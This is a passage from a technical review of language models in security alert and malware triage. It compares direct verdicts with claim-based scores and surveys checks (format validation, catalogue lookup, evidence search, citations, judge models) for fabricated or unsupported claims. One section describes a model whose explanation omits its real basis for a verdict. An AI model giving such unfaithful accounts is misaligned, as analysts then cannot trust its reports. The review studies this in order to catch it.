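Direct verdicts were more accurate for every model. They stayed ahead even when the researchers used the thresholds that worked best on the test programs, so badly chosen thresholds don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that a sum treats each claim separately, so it can't account for two features that are ordinary alone but suspicious together. The prompts and output formats also differed, and the study doesn't isolate the cause.

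The result doesn't hold for every model. For the older Gemma3-27B, verdicts from claims were 16.3 points more accurate than direct verdicts, which had raised alerts on many harmless programs. The provider withdrew this model during the study.

Some of the accuracy of direct verdicts may come from features that an analyst would not accept as reasons. In this collection, a simple classifier that used only the type of processor a program was built for reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on malicious and harmless programs) of 86.9% on Windows programs and 84.3% on Linux programs. Direct verdicts also did better among programs for the same type of processor, so processor type alone can't explain their lead. But the evidence still included product and publisher names, which a model could use to recognize a program without understanding what it does.

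### What the calculation guarantees

The design guarantees that anyone can trace a verdict to the claims and weights that produced it. Recalculating 9,456 stored verdicts, including 2,366 from models no longer available, gave the same label every time. An organization can also change the weights and see the effect without running the model again. The choice of formula greatly affects the label; on the same records, the tested formula and the system's default one agreed in only 49.5% of cases.

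The design doesn't guarantee that the claims are true. A second model call can mark claims as unsupported, but the tested formula ignores these marks. If the model had invented the claim about the service, the claim would still have added 2.5 points and changed the verdict from benign to suspicious under GLM-5.2's threshold. The analyst could see which claim had changed the verdict, but would have to check it against the evidence to discover that it was false.

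The calculation also doesn't show why the model made those claims or chose those severities. For example, a model could recognize a file by its name and then describe the file's ordinary functions as severe threats. The score would follow from those claims, but the explanation would omit the real reason for the verdict, which was the file's name.

The model's part of the process also varies. In ten repeated runs with three models, decisions to raise an alert were less consistent when the verdict came from claims than when the model gave it directly. Removing certain indicators from the evidence reduced the share of malicious programs that triggered an alert by 29.2 percentage points with claims and by 10.0 with direct verdicts. These tests measured changes in the verdicts. Testing whether a claim is faithful would require removing the evidence behind it and checking whether the model still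 makes the claim.

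## Checks that catch fabricated and unsupported claims

A security team can run checks on an explanation before an analyst reads it. Short programs can test whether a value has the right form, exists in a catalogue or appears in the evidence. A second model or a person usually has to check claims about what an attacker did.

Esposito (2025), in *LLMs in the SIEM Loop*, a master's thesis from Turin, designs a system that combines most of these checks. Each model in it works under a contract, meaning that it receives a fixed kind of input and must return a fixed kind of output. A validator then tests the output in three stages:

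1. The output must have the promised form, with every required field present and every number in a sensible range.
2. Its content must agree with the evidence. Times must fall within the period of the log, users and computers must match it, and ATT&CK numbers must exist. If the model claims that a program contacted an address, that address must appear in the log's network fields or in a background document that the model cites.
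3. It must satisfy the organization's policy, such as a minimum confidence or a rule that two models must agree before the system acts.

The validator accepts the output or rejects it with a reason. It doesn't correct claims, and nothing in the process can change the original evidence. Esposito tested only the two model steps that come before the validator, so the thesis has no results for the checks, but it shows what kinds of errors they would have to catch.

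### Format validation and catalogue lookup

Format validation checks each item against a pattern. An IPv4 address, for example, must have four numbers from 0 to 255. This catches a truncated CVE number or "N/A" in place of an address, but it does not catch a fabricated value in the correct format.

A catalogue lookup compares the CVE or ATT&CK numbers in an explanation with the published records. It removes a CVE number that has no record, but it accepts a real one that is unrelated to the case.

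Esposito's experiment shows that a lookup can do little to check ATT&CK labels. It used 70 simulated attacks from Atomic Red Team on a Windows computer, each demonstrating one technique. GPT-4o summarized the logs of each attack in a sentence or two. From that summary, GPT-4o and a version of Mistral-7B trained further on threat reports each tried to name the techniques. The counts below are calculated from the published scores.

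| Model | Techniques counted | Right | Precision | Recall | Only the right technique named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 208 | 39 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 2 of 70 runs |
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 18 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 17 of 70 runs |

The true precision is probably lower, because the scoring program printed in the thesis ignores any technique that isn't a correct answer somewhere in the test. Mistral-7B's printed answers contain at least 74 technique numbers, but its scores account for only 63.

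The wrong answers that did count, 169 from GPT-4o and 45 from Mistral-7B, are therefore all real techniques from the test's list, so a catalogue lookup would have accepted them. Some may be right, because Esposito launched the attacks from PowerShell and the answer key lists only one technique per run.

### Searching the evidence for exact values

A literal search checks whether every address, hash, file path and time in the explanation appears in the evidence. The program first has to decode any encoded commands. It also has to allow for different spellings of the same value, since analysts often write 192.0.2.10 as 192[.]0[.]2[.]10 so that nobody opens the address by accident.

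The search catches invented values and copying errors, but it misses a real value in the wrong role, such as the address of the company's own mail server presented as the attacker's. Esposito's rule for network fields is stricter than a search of the whole log because it rejects an address that appears only in a file name or a comment. An even stricter check could require the process, the address and the time to appear in the same record.

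The program needs to treat background articles separately from the log. If it searches both together, an address from an article about another attack will pass as evidence in this one.

### Definitions supplied before the model answers

Retrieving technique definitions prevents errors rather than catching them. A program selects the ATT&CK entries that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall the technique numbers. Such a list raised the hit rate in kernel-log tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, and added context helped GPT-4 in eX-NIDS.

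Definitions help a model choose between labels, but they contain no information about the specific case. In the sentence tests by Ryan, Noor and colleagues, most answers were wrong even with definitions.

The definitions must also be up to date. Esposito's design limits retrieval to approved sources, checks their dates and records which passages the model received.

### A citation for each claim

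In a stricter design, the model must cite a numbered log record for every claim. A program can check that the record exists and contains the values in the claim. A person still has to judge whether the record supports the claim, because the model could attach "PowerShell stole the passwords" to a real record that shows only PowerShell starting. In the industrial control study, every cited token matched the evidence, but this couldn't show whether the tokens had influenced the verdict.

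*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* describes a related design for money-laundering alerts. A program rejects citations of nonexistent items, as well as amounts and dates that conflict with the evidence. It returns the specific error to the model, which writes a corrected version.

In the full system, 98% of citations pointed to an existing item, but only 88% of sentences cited items that contained the names and figures mentioned. Checking that a cited item exists is therefore a weaker test than checking that it contains those details. The other 2% of citations are surprising, since the program should reject any citation to a nonexistent item. Some records may have gone through after a failed repair. The study didn't test the system without the repair step, so that step's contribution is unknown. It also used synthetic data.

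Phan and colleagues built a similar check into DeepFaith, their system for incident reports. It doesn't work from raw logs. An earlier detector supplies the likely stage of the attack, the important events and times, and the reason for its chosen response. DeepFaith then works in four steps:

1. A program turns this material into labeled text fields.
2. It puts them into a prompt that forbids unsupported claims.
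3. Llama 2 13B writes the report, with more cautious wording if the detector was less certain.
4. A verifier splits the report into claims and compares them with the fields. If fewer than 80% have a match, the model writes the report again.

The paper compares DeepFaith with three simpler methods and with versions that lack one component.

| Method | Claims supported by the evidence |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 68% |
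| Fixed template | 72% |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 75% |
| DeepFaith without the verifier | 86% |
| DeepFaith | 92% |

The verifier reduced unsupported claims from 14% to 8%. Most of the improvement over a plain prompt came earlier, from organizing the evidence and telling the model to use only that evidence. The 92% figure may also overstate the system's performance, because DeepFaith selects its reports by the same score that Phan and colleagues use to evaluate them.

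The 80% threshold applies to the whole report, so false claims can pass along with true ones. In the paper's example, a report passes with a score of 0.83, which would mean one unsupported claim if the report made six. Rejecting unsupported claims individually would be safer.

### Review by the same model or a separate judge

Asking a model to check its own work needs no additional software. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on ALERT-BENCH, a set of 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network and computer activity, 225 of which belonged to an attack. GPT-4.1 received one alert at a time, searched a SIEM for related records, and decided whether to dismiss the alert or escalate it to an analyst.

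Two of the five methods compared include self-review. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its decision and revises it. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that would test its decision, answers them and then revises the decision.

Tsegai and colleagues also built AIDA, which divides the work among three roles. An investigator searches for evidence and gives a verdict. A challenger, who sees the verdict and the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. A judge then decides or orders another round of searches.

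| Reviewer | Decisions corrected | Decisions spoiled | F1 before review | F1 after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| AIDA's judge | 31 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

(The 0.90 is calculated from the published counts.)

The two self-reviews failed in different ways. Self-Refine mostly turned dismissals into escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. In 74 of its 95 changes, the model had found no new record during the review, so it had only reinterpreted the evidence it already had. About half of Chain-of-Verification's changes turned escalations into dismissals, and it caught 67 attacks, down from 121.

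AIDA's judge changed decisions only from escalation to dismissal, and all 31 alerts it changed were harmless. In one, the investigator flagged seven successful mail logins within three minutes as suspicious. The challenger pointed out that the log contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and the judge dismissed the alert. The judge did not escalate any of the seven attacks that the investigator had dismissed.

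All three roles used GPT-4.1 in separate calls, so the result doesn't show that a reviewer must be a different model. Hiding the investigator's reasoning may have helped, but the judge also had stricter instructions about evidence. The reviewers worked on different investigations, and AIDA's investigator made far fewer errors.

On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigator alone had an F1 of 0.917, compared with 0.952 for all three roles together, but this difference could be due to chance. The evidence for giving the final decision to a judge is stronger. When the challenger decided instead, F1 fell to 0.895 and false alarms rose from one to nine.

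The comparison of all the methods covers only one attack scenario, and the attacks in it varied little. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules would have reached an F1 of 0.989, higher than AIDA's, although choosing those rules would have required knowing which alerts were attacks. Only AIDA was also tested on a second scenario, where its F1 on 337 alerts was 0.927.

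The study also scores only the verdicts, so a correct decision to escalate could count as a success even if its explanation included an invented address or theft. The results show that self-review can change a correct verdict to a wrong one, but the study does not test whether it also makes correct statements in an explanation wrong.

### When a search finds nothing

An explanation may say that no other suspicious activity surrounds an alert. A literal search can't check such a claim, because there is no value to look for.

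Tsegai and colleagues found that models relied heavily on the absence of records. ReAct, a method in which each result guides the next search, dismissed 98.6% of attacks when its searches returned no records and 30.3% when at least one search returned records. In 211 of the 602 attacks that the five methods missed, the investigation had found no records.

The same kind of investigation also led models to correctly dismiss 937 harmless alerts. Attacks made up 211 of all 1,148 such dismissals (18.4%), close to their 18.0% share of the whole sample, so an alert that a model dismissed after finding nothing was about as likely to be part of an attack as one picked at random.

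A search can come back empty because it covered the wrong hour, computer or address. To check a claim that something is absent, a reviewer needs the search terms and the time period as well as the result. AIDA records an empty search separately from a failed one and treats the empty search as a gap in the evidence unless it helps establish a harmless explanation. The judge may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or the investigation was sufficiently complete.

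These rules don't remove the problem. In the second scenario, AIDA's investigator searched for a web path that appeared only once in a long scan and found nothing but the original alert. The challenger and the judge had only that evidence and agreed with the wrong dismissal.

### Agreement between models and review by analysts

Esposito's design can require two models to agree before the system accepts a result. In the 70 Windows runs, GPT-4o and Mistral-7B both named the right technique 16 times, so this rule would have discarded 23 of GPT-4o's 39 right answers. In at least 34 runs, they also agreed on a technique that was not the correct answer. In 21 of those, it was PowerShell, which may have been a fair description of how the attacks ran.

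The two models read the same summary, which probably explains much of their agreement. If the summary contains a false detail, both can repeat it. A second model is a better check when it reads the original evidence.

An analyst can also use information that isn't in the log, such as whether an administrator had planned maintenance that night. But analysts are an imperfect standard, and two researchers who rated the same explanations for AuditBench agreed only moderately. Tsegai and colleagues haven't yet tested whether AIDA's records help analysts work faster or overrule wrong decisions.

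### The checks applied to the four faults

| Check | Fabricated | Misapplied | Unsupported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format validation | Only malformed values | No | No | No |
| Catalogue lookup | Nonexistent CVE and ATT&CK numbers | Only if the number and name disagree | No | No |
| Literal search of the evidence | Values absent from the evidence | No | Only invented values | No |
| Definitions before answering | Prevents some invented numbers | Prevents some wrong labels | No | No |
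| Citation for each claim | Values absent from the cited record | Only if a reviewer judges the fit | Only if a reviewer judges the support | No |
| Separate model | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Analyst | Yes, with the evidence and catalogue | Often | Often | Only by experiment |

The invented PowerShell explanation passes format validation because all its numbers and addresses have the right form. The catalogue lookup then removes the CVE number. If the program also compares names, it flags T1059.003, the number for the Windows Command Shell. If the prompt includes the definitions, the model can replace that number with T1059.001, the one for PowerShell.

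The literal search rejects 198.51.100.23, which appears in neither the log nor the decoded command. The log has no record of a program reading passwords, so the model can't cite one to support its claim of password theft. It might cite the record of PowerShell starting instead, and a reviewer would have to notice that this record doesn't show a theft.

The last sentence passes every check because the log contains the time 03:12. Only a removal test, or a design such as *MARS* that calculates the verdict from the claims, could show whether the verdict depended on the time.

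### What the checks cost

Strict checks can reject true statements, as DeepFaith's comparison with a fixed template suggests. The template copies most of its content from the evidence, yet the verifier counted 28% of the template's claims as unsupported. A separate error count in the same paper puts the template's rate of invented events at only 5.2%. Either the verifier failed to recognize true claims, or the template's standard phrases added unsupported ones. Phan and colleagues do not report how often the verifier's matching was wrong.

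Checks are especially likely to remove useful inferences. An analyst may want to know that an encoded command could be an attempt to hide what a script does, but no log contains that statement. A system that deletes every statement without a literal match would reduce the explanation to a list of events. The system could instead label such statements as inferences and show the records behind them. The money-laundering system does something similar by listing missing and contradictory evidence separately.

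If the local copy of the catalogue is outdated, the lookup may reject a genuine CVE number that is too new to be in it. The lookup may also accept a false record that MITRE has since withdrawn, as with the SQLite flaws.

Models can also return outdated technique numbers. In at least six of Esposito's runs, GPT-4o returned T1086, which was the number for PowerShell until MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020. In three of those runs, it also listed the current number, T1059.001, as though the two were separate techniques. A simple lookup would reject T1086, but a better one would replace it with T1059.001.

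Format checks, lookups and literal searches need no model calls, but a separate judge requires them. AIDA cost about $0.109 per alert with GPT-4.1, compared with $0.016 for the simplest method in the study, where the model makes a few searches and answers once. At 10,000 alerts a day, that is about $1,090 a day instead of $160.

Most of AIDA's added token use came from running all three roles. On the 300-alert subset, the investigator alone used 6,737 tokens per alert, the investigator and judge together used 15,383, and the full system used 36,988. Without the challenger, F1 was 0.946 instead of 0.952, a difference too small to show that the challenger was worth the additional 21,605 tokens per alert.
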